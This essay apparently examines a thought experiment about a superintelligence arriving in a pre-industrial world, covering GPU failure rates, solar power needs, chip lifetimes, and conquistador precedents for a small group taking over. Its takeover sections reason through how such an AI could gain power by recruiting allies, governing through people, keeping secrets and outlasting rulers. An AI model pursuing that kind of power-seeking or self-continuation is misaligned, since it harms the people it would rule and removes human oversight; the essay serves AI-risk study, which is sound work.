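# Physical limits on a superintelligence: from a pre-industrial start to making its own chips

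## The thought experiment and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a similar idea, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of such systems, quoted Good's definition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A superintelligence would still have to obey physical laws. It would need electricity, computer chips to run on and some means of moving matter, all of which a worldwide industrial economy now supplies.

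In the thought experiment, a superintelligence finds itself in a world with farming, craft and animal power but no engines, electricity or machine industry. The questions are what it could do there and how long it would take.

People who study AI risk ask this because forecasts about AI tend not to separate the AI's capability from the mines, power stations and factories it would inherit from humans. A prediction that AI will remake the world within a few years depends on both. An AI with a pre-industrial start would inherit almost nothing, which makes it easier to see how much its intelligence contributes. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI makes a related criticism, that researchers have thought hard about how good AIs might become and rather little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes picking one technology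 and defining it concretely, stating what the AIs are assumed to be like, and then estimating the time and resources they would need.

The obvious technology to pick here is the chip, because a system that runs on chips but cannot make them is limited to the ones it already has. A chip is a small piece of silicon with many transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. Connected in the right pattern, the switches do arithmetic and store numbers, and running an AI system consists of a very large amount of arithmetic. One H100, the Nvidia processor that companies used to train many mid-2020s AI models, has about 80 billion transistors.

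### From bicycles to computers

Sending modern knowledge into the past is an old device in fiction, as in Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), and it appeared early in arguments about AI. On the forum LessWrong, the user XiXiDu asked whether 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists, sent back in time, could easily wipe out the Roman empire. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of AI, posed a more useful version of the question in a 2020 post on cultural accumulation. Some of her acquaintances had been discussing the claim that certain people alive today would have a real chance of taking over the world if they were sent back. She found that implausible, and asked the milder question of whether a person sent back a thousand years could gain more social power than they can in their own time.

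Her first reason is that most people do not know how their own technology works. They cannot draw a bicycle correctly, and Grace guesses that an average person could not rebuild even a nutcracker at short notice in the year 1200. One reader thought this unfair and bet $500 that a weekend of thinking was enough to reconstruct a working bicycle from memory. The reader filmed the attempt, but it was hard to tell whether the videos held enough detail to show real competence, and they called the bet off.

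Expertise is of limited help. Grace supposes that a bicycle builder could probably introduce bicycles 600 years early, but they would not be very rideable, because the builder would lack the machines that make the parts and might not know what those machines are like. A silicon chip designer would be worse off, because chips depend on too many layers of other technologies.

Then she sends the whole of 2020 society, including every specialist, and finds that this might fail too. Each generation inherits tools and the knowledge of how to use them to make slightly better ones. People who start with the tools of 1200 have improved some of them by 1220, and they teach their children to use the improved versions. The older tools go out of use, and the skill of making them is lost. After eight centuries of this, people know how to make modern goods with modern equipment, but possibly nobody knows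 how to get from medieval equipment to modern equipment. On this view, humanity has been accumulating something like the best instructions for its current situation, and many of those instructions are embodied in physical objects.

Bootstrapping means using simple tools to make better ones, then using those to make better ones still. Grace worries that the early steps are missing. This is probably too pessimistic, because historians and archaeologists have recovered many old methods, and people still know how to smelt bronze. But the worry has some force, because part of any craft is tacit knowledge, know-how that people hold through practice and habit and that nobody has fully written down.

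A superintelligence with a complete technical library escapes all of the first difficulty and most of the second. It knows what a bicycle chain looks like and knows about the machine that stamps the links, but it doesn't have that machine. Another reader of Grace's post argued more plainly that people who travel back without their belongings have become far poorer, and that many of them would end up working in farming and construction.

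### Choices that decide the answer

People who disagree about the thought experiment are often picturing different versions of it. "Pre-industrial", for example, can describe many different starting conditions. *Romae Industriae*, an essay on whether ancient Rome could have industrialised, shows how much local detail matters. Some Roman potteries could fire 40,000 pots at once, which is a reason to want coal. A steam engine, however, is worth building only where somebody needs to turn heat into rotation. The historian Bret Devereaux holds that textile-making alone creates enough of that need, while the essay points to Roman grain mills, sawmills, water pumps, bellows and ore hammers. A superintelligence could think of uses for an engine before there was a market for them, but it could not create a coal seam, so geography would matter to it more than commerce.

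It is less clear whether an earlier date helps or hurts, and Grace's readers disagreed about it. One argued that a wider gap in knowledge would stop rival rulers from copying the newcomer's inventions. Another argued that slower ships and worse roads would keep most of the world out of reach for longer.

The system must also arrive with a computer and a power source, since it cannot run without them. This hardware limits how many copies of the system can run at once, a constraint that discussions of AI usually lack. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, emphasizes copying. Its page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* puts the number of copies of GPT-5 running in August 2025 at around 200,000, and notes that software can spread to as many computers as are available. In 1200, the only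 computers available are those that arrived with the system. Epoch AI offers, as an example of an assumption one might make, an AI that can do the job of a remote worker on the computing power of a single H100. On that assumption, fifty chips can run fifty workers, and adding another worker requires making another chip.

Greater speed, however, needs no new hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the same website, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an estimate of what physics allows on existing hardware. Nobody has measured a working mind at that speed, but it is fair to grant a superintelligence this speed for the sake of argument.

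A superintelligence also needs actuators, which are anything that turns a decision into physical action, such as human workers, robots or machine tools. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI might expand physical production, predicts that AI will begin by directing human labour and move on to robots once people can work no more efficiently. In a pre-industrial world, the first stage could last a very long time. In the short story *The Oracle's Gift*, an oracle gives an ancient city the blueprints for a far more advanced one. In one ending, the half-built machines become curiosities for scholars. In the other, the oracle guides the craftsmen's hands until the new city is finished, but nobody who lives there understands it.

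The thought experiment must also specify how much the system knows on arrival. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who both worked on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, Dwarkesh Patel said he would rather send back ordinary humans who know the last 2,000 years of history than a superintelligence that doesn't. Kokotajlo disagreed. He thought a superintelligence in Rome could guess from first principles that engines and automobiles were possible, and would learn more than a human from each thing it tried. How far thought can replace experiments is disputed, and giving the system modern science avoids having to settle that question at the outset.

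Modern science still leaves out a good deal of local knowledge. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who writes about European explorers starving in places where the inhabitants ate well. Alexander answered that Aboriginal Australians had a head start of some 50,000 years, and that a team of ethnobotanists could find out which plants are safe in much less time. He is surely right, and a newcomer on good terms with the inhabitants could ask them.

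Kokotajlo assumed that Rome was about 2,000 years from the Industrial Revolution and wondered whether visitors from the present could bring it about in 200 years, or in 20. He did not claim to know. The difference between the two figures comes from the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines, or a whole economy, takes to double. If a stock starts at size N and doubles every T years, its size after t years is N × 2^(t/T). Growing a millionfold takes about twenty doublings, which means 20 years if each doubling takes one year and 200 years if each takes ten. Such growth looks unimpressive for most of that time, because halfway through, the stock is still only about a thousandth of its final size.

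In the base case, used from here on, a superintelligence with all of recorded modern knowledge runs on a small cluster of modern AI chips powered by solar panels. It can see, hear and speak through ordinary cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, but it has no robots. Nearby is an agrarian society that works iron, keeps draught animals and can write, roughly at the level of much of Eurasia in 1200. There is no deadline, so the question is how many years each stage takes.

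### Takeover, self-sufficiency and colonisation

Whether an AI could take over is a separate question from whether it could build a civilisation of machines, because it could do either without the other.

Takeover means gaining lasting command over the people and resources of a region or of the world. Physically, it requires followers, food for them, and somewhat better arms and organisation than the neighbours have, but not chipmaking. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world robustly while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. In the base case, the machine would depend on humans for every physical task, including wiping dust off its solar panels, even if it ruled an empire.

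Self-sufficiency is the ability of an AI and its machines to maintain and copy themselves without human work. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra tests for it by asking whether the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build both the buildings to house the chips and the power plants to run them, all using robots that they could also repair and replace. In an interview with Clara Collier, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra summarized these needs as factories, mines, fabs (chip factories) and robots to operate them all. An AI that wiped out humanity before it had these things would also destroy itself.

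Colonisation is the open-ended expansion of self-sufficient industry over new territory, on Earth or beyond it. It needs everything self-sufficiency needs, in a form that can be rebuilt from the materials and energy available in the new place. Cotra expects that AIs growing towards hard physical limits would repeatedly have to find new sources of power and raw materials, and would probably end up colonising space.

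### Two answers

Some writers argue that a modest lead is enough for one group to dominate another. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their website that groups of humans have repeatedly done this with "relatively small advantages in science, technology, and strategic planning". In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo made the same argument about the conquistadors, whose technology and cunning he described as "better but not that much better". On industry, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a handful of humans began naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, though "we're not that smart", so a superintelligence should not find doing the same especially hard, particularly if it can start from the industry humans already have.

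The savannah argument shows that it is possible to get from bare hands to chips. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly this can be done, since humans took roughly 300,000 years, and it ends with a concession about the very thing the thought experiment removes.

The other school holds that matter, energy and labour determine the pace of progress. In the discussion of XiXiDu's question, a user called Bugmaster considered a modern engineer who knows how to make steel, refine petroleum and design circuits, but is stranded among the Romans or the Aztecs. Even after enslaving everyone on the continent, Bugmaster wrote, "you still wouldn't be able to make a single CPU" (the main processor chip of a computer). Bugmaster thought a patient, lucky and long-lived engineer might get something going within a century, but the Romans would have that same century to stop it.

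These two positions conflict less than their holders think, because the first is strongest on takeover and the second on self-sufficiency. They do disagree about how useful fast thinking is. One participant replied to Bugmaster that a digital mind could fit thousands of years of planning into the time available. Another answered that the century in question was a century of other people's physical work, and that "real-world changes happen on real-world timetables". A system running at 10,000 times human speed could do a million years of thinking in that century, but its chips and solar panels would still age a hundred years.

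## How long the first computer would last

In the base case, nobody alive can make a replacement for any of the superintelligence's chips. The chips will fail one after another, and the system will stop for good when too few are left to run it. Everything needed to make new ones, from the mines to the fab, has to exist before then.

### How chips and servers fail

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that does many calculations at once. The thinnest wires inside a GPU are only tens of nanometres wide and carry very dense currents. Over the years, the moving electrons push metal atoms along the wire until a gap opens or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. Engineers call this electromigration and usually estimate the average time to failure with Black's equation:

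MTTF = A × j^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

Here j is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy an atom needs to break loose. Engineers fit A and n to test results, and n is often close to 2. Temperature is in the exponent, so a small change in it can change the wire's lifetime a lot. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value, cooling a wire from 80 °C to 50 °C makes it last about eight times as long.

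Solder joints crack after enough cycles of heating and cooling. A chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints between them.

Error-correcting circuits give memory some protection. They repair a single wrong bit automatically, but they can only detect two wrong bits in the same stretch of data. When that happens, a recent Nvidia GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare row, until it has no spares left, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, where one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the chip.

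The parts around the chips age too. Fan bearings wear out, capacitors in power supplies degrade, dust blocks the airflow and damp corrodes the contacts. The Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2018, and its GPUs began to fail unexpectedly in 2016. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the cause to silver sulphide corroding a resistor on the circuit boards. Sulphur in the air causes this kind of corrosion, so a superintelligence should keep ore smelting and coal burning away from its computer.

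### Measured failure rates

People arguing about how long AI chips last often cite a failure rate of 9% a year. The figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which lists everything that interrupted Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused another 72, which is equivalent to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip died, and Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times during the run.

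Newer data from Meta show a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The same two causes account for 30% of these interruptions, or roughly 3% a year per chip if each server holds eight. This is probably a little low, because it leaves out some GPU faults that Meta filed under connection problems. The engineers credit part of the improvement to isolating faulty GPUs quickly, which is easier for a company with plenty of other GPUs.

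Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or about 17.5% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor.

For a machine without a supplier, it matters a lot how many of these faults are permanent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips over 55 days. It lists ten GPU faults, equivalent to 13% of the chips a year, but the standard remedy for each type is a reset, a reboot or a restart. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

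All these clusters were fairly young. Hardware typically has many failures at first, then a long period of random failures at a steady rate, then a rising number as parts wear out. *AIReSim* (2026) uses this "bathtub" curve in its model of AI clusters. Data from the steady period don't show when the rise will begin.

The best evidence comes from Titan, although its GPUs were much older models. Of the 19,319 Titan GPUs analyzed in *SSH-Net* (2026), 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error as their first failure and 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the computer. GPUs at the top of each cabinet, where the cooling air arrived last, were less reliable than those at the bottom. From the survival curves, Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled third of the machine were still working after three years. After six years,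 more than 90% were still working in the best positions and more than 60% in the worst.

Goedecke was replying to a popular claim that AI chips last three years at most, which he traced to an anonymous Google employee in what was probably a paid interview. Some shorter estimates are based on economics. An expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years but to be worth running for only three to five, because newer chips do more work. There would be no newer chips to buy in 1200, so only the physical lifetime matters. AI Impacts estimates that at five to seven years, but Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use.

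Electronics can last far longer. NASA launched the two Voyager space probes in 1977, and both were still running on their original computers in the mid-2020s. When a chip holding part of Voyager 1's memory failed in 2023, engineers moved the software to other parts of the memory. But those computers use little power, and there is no damp or dust in space. Their chips also have a much larger feature size (the width of the smallest structures a chipmaking process can print) than an H100. Because of these differences, Voyager's half-century of operation is rather poor evidence that an H100 could last as long.

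The system's stored knowledge is easier to preserve. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) reports 13,224 hard-drive failures in 882,851 drive-years at the storage company Backblaze, which means about 1.5% of drives failed per year. Backblaze splits each object into 20 pieces, any 17 of which are enough to restore it. A superintelligence could do the same with its files and rebuild the missing pieces whenever a drive failed.

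### The power budget

AI chips need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have power limits of 1,000 and 1,100 watts. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) found that they drew 36–97% of those limits, depending on the task. Nvidia has reportedly raised the limit for its next generation, Rubin, from 1,800 to 2,300 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*).

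A server also needs power for its processors, networking and cooling. Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kilowatts for a server with eight Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows about 225 kilowatts for a rack of eight such servers, or about 28 kilowatts per server.

Even at a sunny site, solar panels average only about a fifth of their rated power because of nights and bad weather. One 24-kilowatt server running day and night therefore needs about 120 kilowatts of panels, or 300 large panels covering about 600 square metres. To get through a 14-hour night, it also needs about 340 kilowatt-hours of storage, or more than two tonnes of lithium batteries. A thousand chips fill 125 servers and would need 37,500 panels, so the "small cluster" of the base case needs a solar farm if all of it is to run at once.

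The panels would probably outlast the chips. They typically lose about half a percent of their output each year, so a panel would still produce three-quarters of its original power after 54 years if its glass didn't break and its contacts didn't corrode. Lithium batteries wear out sooner, often within 10 to 20 years of daily use. Many of the electronics that regulate the current also wear out before the panels.

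Once the batteries died, the system could run only in daylight, so its solder would heat up and cool down every day. The superintelligence might do better to have new batteries made. A lead–acid battery consists of lead plates in sulphuric acid, and craftsmen in 1200 already worked lead, so batteries are one of the few parts of the computer that a pre-industrial society could plausibly replace.

### An argument about salvage

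In the comments on his essay "Foom and Doom 1", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed a commenter's claim that robots, chips and solar cells would stop working within weeks or months without human industry. He asked the commenter to suppose that every human died at once, leaving a single chip running an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could start another copy of the AI each time they salvaged another chip and panel, and they could build more robots from scrap. Byrnes asked what exactly would break so soon.

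The commenter answered that the power stations would fail and the electricity grid would collapse within days. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel in the story for this reason. He granted that connecting a chip to it takes some work, since many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could manage with car batteries and wire. The commenter had not noticed that the AI did not need the grid. Given that, they agreed that it could rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

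Byrnes seems right that nothing essential would break within months. His claim that GPUs are reported to last for decades goes beyond what anyone has measured on modern ones, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he assumes hundreds of millions of spare GPUs in homes and data centres. A pre-industrial world would have nothing to salvage, making new chips involves hundreds of difficult steps, and local people would have to do the repairs that Byrnes assigns to robots.

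### Working out the deadline

Suppose the system arrives with 1,000 chips and needs eight of them, one server's worth, to run at all. If every chip has the same risk of failing each year, however old it is, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0 × exp(−λt)

where N0 is the starting number and λ is the yearly failure rate. The time until eight are left is ln(1,000/8)/λ, or 4.83/λ. With λ at 9% a year, the cluster lasts about 54 years. The lower rate from Salpekar and colleagues gives about 150 years, and the rate that Epoch AI assumes gives 28.

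These figures assume that somebody can move working chips out of broken servers. If nobody can, and the eight chips have to be in the same server, a server is lost as soon as one of its chips fails. Servers therefore fail at eight times the rate of individual chips, and the last complete server is gone after about seven years. Teaching a few people to swap chips, or linking chips in different servers by cable, could keep the computer running for more than 40 years longer.

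Ageing is a bigger problem. At a constant 9% the average chip lasts 11 years, and the last eight must last nearly five times as long as the average. If chips wear out, almost none will do that. A common way to model wear-out is the Weibull formula:

N(t) = N0 × exp(−(t/η)^k)

Here η sets the timescale, and a k above 1 makes the failure rate rise with age. If half the chips have failed by the AI Impacts lifetime of five to seven years, and k is 5, the cluster is down to eight chips after seven to ten years. The value of k is a guess at how sharply wear-out sets in. With a k of 3, which makes wear-out more gradual, and a lifetime of six years, the cluster reaches eight chips after 11 to 12 years.

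Starting with more chips would help only a little. Even a hundred million chips, all running from the first day, would last about 180 years at a constant failure rate of 9% a year, or about 11 years with k = 5 and a lifetime of six years.

Leaving most of the chips switched off helps much more. If the system runs eight at a time, each wears out after six years of use, and 1% of the stored spares fail every year, the supply lasts about 210 years. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has stored modern chips for nearly that long. The spares would need a dry, sealed and fairly cool place.

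Running the chips slowly would stretch the supply further. By Black's equation, with n at 2, halving the current makes the wires last four times as long even before counting the lower temperature, though it doesn't protect resistors from corrosion or solder from cracking. Early warnings would help too. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that caught some GPU faults at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, typically 17 to 36 hours ahead. In the same cluster, 46% of the recorded faults were in software, and a superintelligence could presumably fix those itself.

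All this care reduces how much thinking the system can do, because one server runs only one copy of it, while the full cluster could run 125. A sensible compromise might be to run the full cluster for the first few months, when there is most to plan, and then store nearly all the servers while the human workers catch up with the plans.

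## Taking power through people and slightly better technology

Storing most of the chips while the workers catch up assumes that the superintelligence has workers who do what it asks. In a society like that of 1200, workers already answer to someone else, such as a landlord, a king or a town council. The superintelligence would have to win these rulers over, replace them or govern through them, and there is a good case that it could.

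A reader replying to Grace's post on LessWrong argued that someone who wants to conquer the world of 1200 needs technology only slightly ahead of their neighbours', not the technology of 2020. With that lead they could take the surrounding region, then use its army to take the next one, and only their best troops would need the better equipment. The reader guessed that a person with the right political skills might need 20 years if they started in 1700 and 200 years if they started in the Stone Age.

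The argument works because people already exist and can act physically on a superintelligence's behalf. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A claimant to power does this by beating rivals in battle and by being a better "Schelling point", the leader people choose because they expect everyone else to choose the same one. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the claimant can start with a small force.

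### Three conquests

Kokotajlo's evidence comes from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, by Kokotajlo's count. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) puts the soldiers at about 400 and the population of the Aztec empire at about 6 million. Cortés made allies of cities that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city fell that August.

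In 25 months his army had grown between 160-fold and 400-fold, which is seven to nine doublings at about three months each. Factories grow far more slowly. An army can grow this fast because its leader recruits adults whom others have already raised, fed and often trained, whereas every new machine has to be built in a workshop.

Cortés's allies also made things for him. The reader who replied to Grace pointed out that they produced many improved spears to his instructions, and that the Spaniards made gunpowder from local materials. A shipwright named Martín López directed the people of Tlaxcala, an allied city, in building 13 boats, which porters carried in pieces to the lake around Tenochtitlan. Local workers with skilled direction can evidently do a lot in a few months. But the boats' most important parts came from the ships that had brought the Spaniards to Mexico. The besiegers also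 built a trebuchet, a large stone-throwing machine, and its first stone went straight up and came down on top of them. They knew how a trebuchet worked, but seem to have lacked the tacit knowledge to build a good one.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, seized him, ruled through him for some months and then killed him. In *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, an introduction to an interview with a historian of the conquest, Wiener counts 167 Spaniards against an empire of 10 million people. The Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, within about a year, but then faced a guerrilla war for 36 years. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, though he could not retake Cuzco. The conquest therefore took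 one year or forty, depending on what counts as lasting control.

In 1506 the Portuguese planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers to do this. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he completed the plan by 1513. His predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, won the most important naval victory of the period, at Diu in 1509. The Worthy House's *Conquerors* (2020), a review of a book by the maritime historian Roger Crowley, dates the Portuguese expansion from 1490 to 1520, so Afonso was continuing a project that already had ships, forts and experienced captains. Even so, he took Goa and Malacca with very few men.

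### What historians make of them

When AI Impacts published the essay, Kokotajlo wrote at the top that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail. He later added that his research had consisted of reading Wikipedia articles. To check his conclusions, he began reading a 1,400-page work by a blind Harvard historian, which must be William Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru from the 1840s. He then read other histories and reported that his conclusions had held up.

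Prescott is an awkward choice to settle the question, because later historians have spent decades revising his version of events. A review of recent scholarship, titled *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, praises Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), which historians still use widely in university teaching. One of the myths Restall rejects is that a handful of exceptional men brought down the empires. Spaniards in the Caribbean had routinely seized rulers, recruited their enemies and found interpreters for a generation before Cortés did the same.

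Restall supports Kokotajlo's argument on this point. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Spaniards must have had some advantage besides technology. He guesses that it was diplomatic and strategic cunning, which came from experience with first contacts that the Aztecs and Incas didn't have. A superintelligence would have accounts of every recorded conquest but no practice in dealing with medieval barons. Kokotajlo supposes that greater intelligence might make up for missing experience. That is plausible, but the conquests can't confirm it, since nobody thinks the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

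Restall attributes more of the Spaniards' success to disease and divisions among native peoples than Kokotajlo does, and he denies that the conquests were complete when the conquerors announced them. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya had no single emperor for the Spaniards to capture, which suggests that a newcomer might find a large, centralised empire easier to take than many small states.

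Kokotajlo also faces the objection that he chose only successful expeditions. His essay maintains that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes. Asked about this after his talk, he said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated on the coast, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Most of these parties never found an empire to conquer, so they aren't exactly failed takeovers. But a superintelligence with one computer gets only one attempt, and the successes are weak evidence about its odds.

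### Disease, allies and reinforcements

Several readers of the essay objected that smallpox, not Spanish skill, had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés, by which time Cortés had already won major allies and taken the emperor hostage. He added that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success.

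He also tried to quantify the objection. Suppose a small lead in technology and cunning let a force take over a region 10,000 times its size. If disease had removed 90% of the enemy's strength, the same lead without disease would be enough to take over a region 1,000 times the force's size, which is still alarming. His critics replied that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. When most people are sick or dying, nobody harvests the crops and the chain of command breaks, so a society that loses 90% of its people might lose nearly all of its ability to resist.

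The critics are right about how epidemics work, and smallpox did kill the emperor who led the resistance in Tenochtitlan after Cortés fled. Kokotajlo seems right that smallpox doesn't explain everything, since tens of thousands of defenders still fought for the city. In the thought experiment, the superintelligence would not have this help, because a computer carries no human diseases and Eurasians in 1200 had lived with smallpox for centuries. It could instead win a following by keeping people alive through clean water and hand-washing, as one of Grace's readers recommended.

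Native allies made up at least 98% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, so one could equally well say that Tlaxcala and its neighbours overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help. Kokotajlo's main point is that a tiny group can use the strength of a large one in this way. But this doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge. They later broke their treaties with their allies, and could probably get away with it because more Spaniards kept arriving.

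Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors completed their conquests more or less without support from home, and the first Spanish force sent after Cortés did come to arrest him. But he recruited its men, and they tripled his strength. Kokotajlo also concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their audiences with emperors by claiming to speak for a powerful state. The superintelligence would have no homeland, no reinforcements and nobody to avenge it. After a victory, its allies would keep it only as long as they needed its advice.

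It is also unclear how big the technological lead has to be. Kokotajlo notes that early guns took about two minutes to reload, that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. But the Spaniards still had a wide lead, because the Aztecs and Incas had neither steel nor horses. The society in the base case has both, so its position is closer to that of Afonso's opponents, who had more cannons and gunpowder than he did in several battles. He beat them with better ships and some local allies, but he won only a chain of fortified ports. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese survived in Asia largely because the great land empires cared little about the sea and the Portuguese deferred to them on land.

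Kokotajlo fairly answers that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had, so capturing it was more than taking a harbour. On this evidence, a small lead could plausibly win a city or a coast in Eurasia within a few years. To win a continent, the superintelligence would have to keep renewing its lead while governing the territory it already held.

### Ruling at a distance

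Before the telegraph, orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Portuguese ships sailed for India around March, to catch the monsoon winds, and arrived around September. Ships returning to Portugal left around January and took about half a year. A governor in Goa who wrote to Lisbon for instructions in January could expect an answer in September of the following year, 20 months later.

Messages moved faster over land, where relay riders with fresh horses could cover about 200 kilometres a day. A province 1,000 kilometres away would therefore wait ten days for the answer to a question. For a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, ten days equal more than 270 years of human thinking. It could use that time to write instructions for far more situations than any human king could foresee, but news of a revolt in the province would still take five days to reach it.

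The superintelligence could shorten these delays fairly early. One of Grace's readers suggested a mechanical telegraph, and France built one in the 1790s. Operators in a line of towers watched each other through telescopes and copied the positions of large wooden arms. In clear weather, a message crossed the 200 kilometres or so between Paris and Lille in minutes. An electric telegraph needs batteries, insulators and wire. Iron wire four millimetres thick weighs about 100 kilograms per kilometre, so a 1,000-kilometre line takes about 100 tonnes. That is a lot for medieval smiths to make, but a determined king could possibly get it done, though sending messages across an ocean would be much harder.

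People who receive messages faster may still be disloyal or misunderstand them. Another of Grace's readers imagined a ruler who tells a distant subordinate to raise morale, and learns months later that the subordinate has put heads on poles at the city gate. To someone raised in that time and place, this was the obvious thing to do. European kings could at least send governors who had gone to the same schools and shared their idea of the empire's purpose. A superintelligence would have to found the schools first, and the reader expected teachers to change or ignore whatever made no sense to them.

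Kokotajlo's conquerors show how delegation fails. Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors. Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander. Pizarro and his fellow conquistadors fought each other in a civil war over Peru, and Pizarro's brother Gonzalo later led a rebellion in which the king's viceroy died.

The reader who had defended easy conquest accepted all this but replied that the conquered peoples had still lost, even though kings often had little control over their governors. This is convincing as an argument about takeover, but less reassuring for a machine with further plans. A king who wants silver can tolerate governors who steal some of it and ignore many of his orders. That lack of control would be unworkable for a machine that needs workers to purify a material to a precise standard year after year.

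Subordinates can also sell what they know. Around 1503, two Milanese gun-founders deserted the Portuguese for Calicut, a rival port in India, and cast cannons for its ruler. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were making their own within a few years. A lead in devices seems to last only until a competent craftsman examines one. The superintelligence could keep inventing, but its workers would have to make each new device, and any of them could leave. Forecasts, codes and good accounts would be easier to keep secret, because it could use them without explaining how it made them.

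Distance did not set a firm limit on the size of premodern empires. The Manchus, a much smaller people than the Chinese, conquered China in the seventeenth century with the help of many Chinese defectors, and their dynasty governed some 300 million people by 1800, long before it had a telegraph. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated, however, that premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that those which grew larger by conquest soon split, as the Mongol empire did within a generation. At 60 million, a medieval ruler would have held only about a sixth of the world's population, which was roughly 400 million in 1200.

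A superintelligence that rationed its chips might stay in power for several human lifetimes and never need an heir. This would give it an advantage over any dynasty, which has to survive the deaths of its rulers. Alexander's empire broke up after he died, and the Mongols fought over the succession.

### A ruler that can be unplugged

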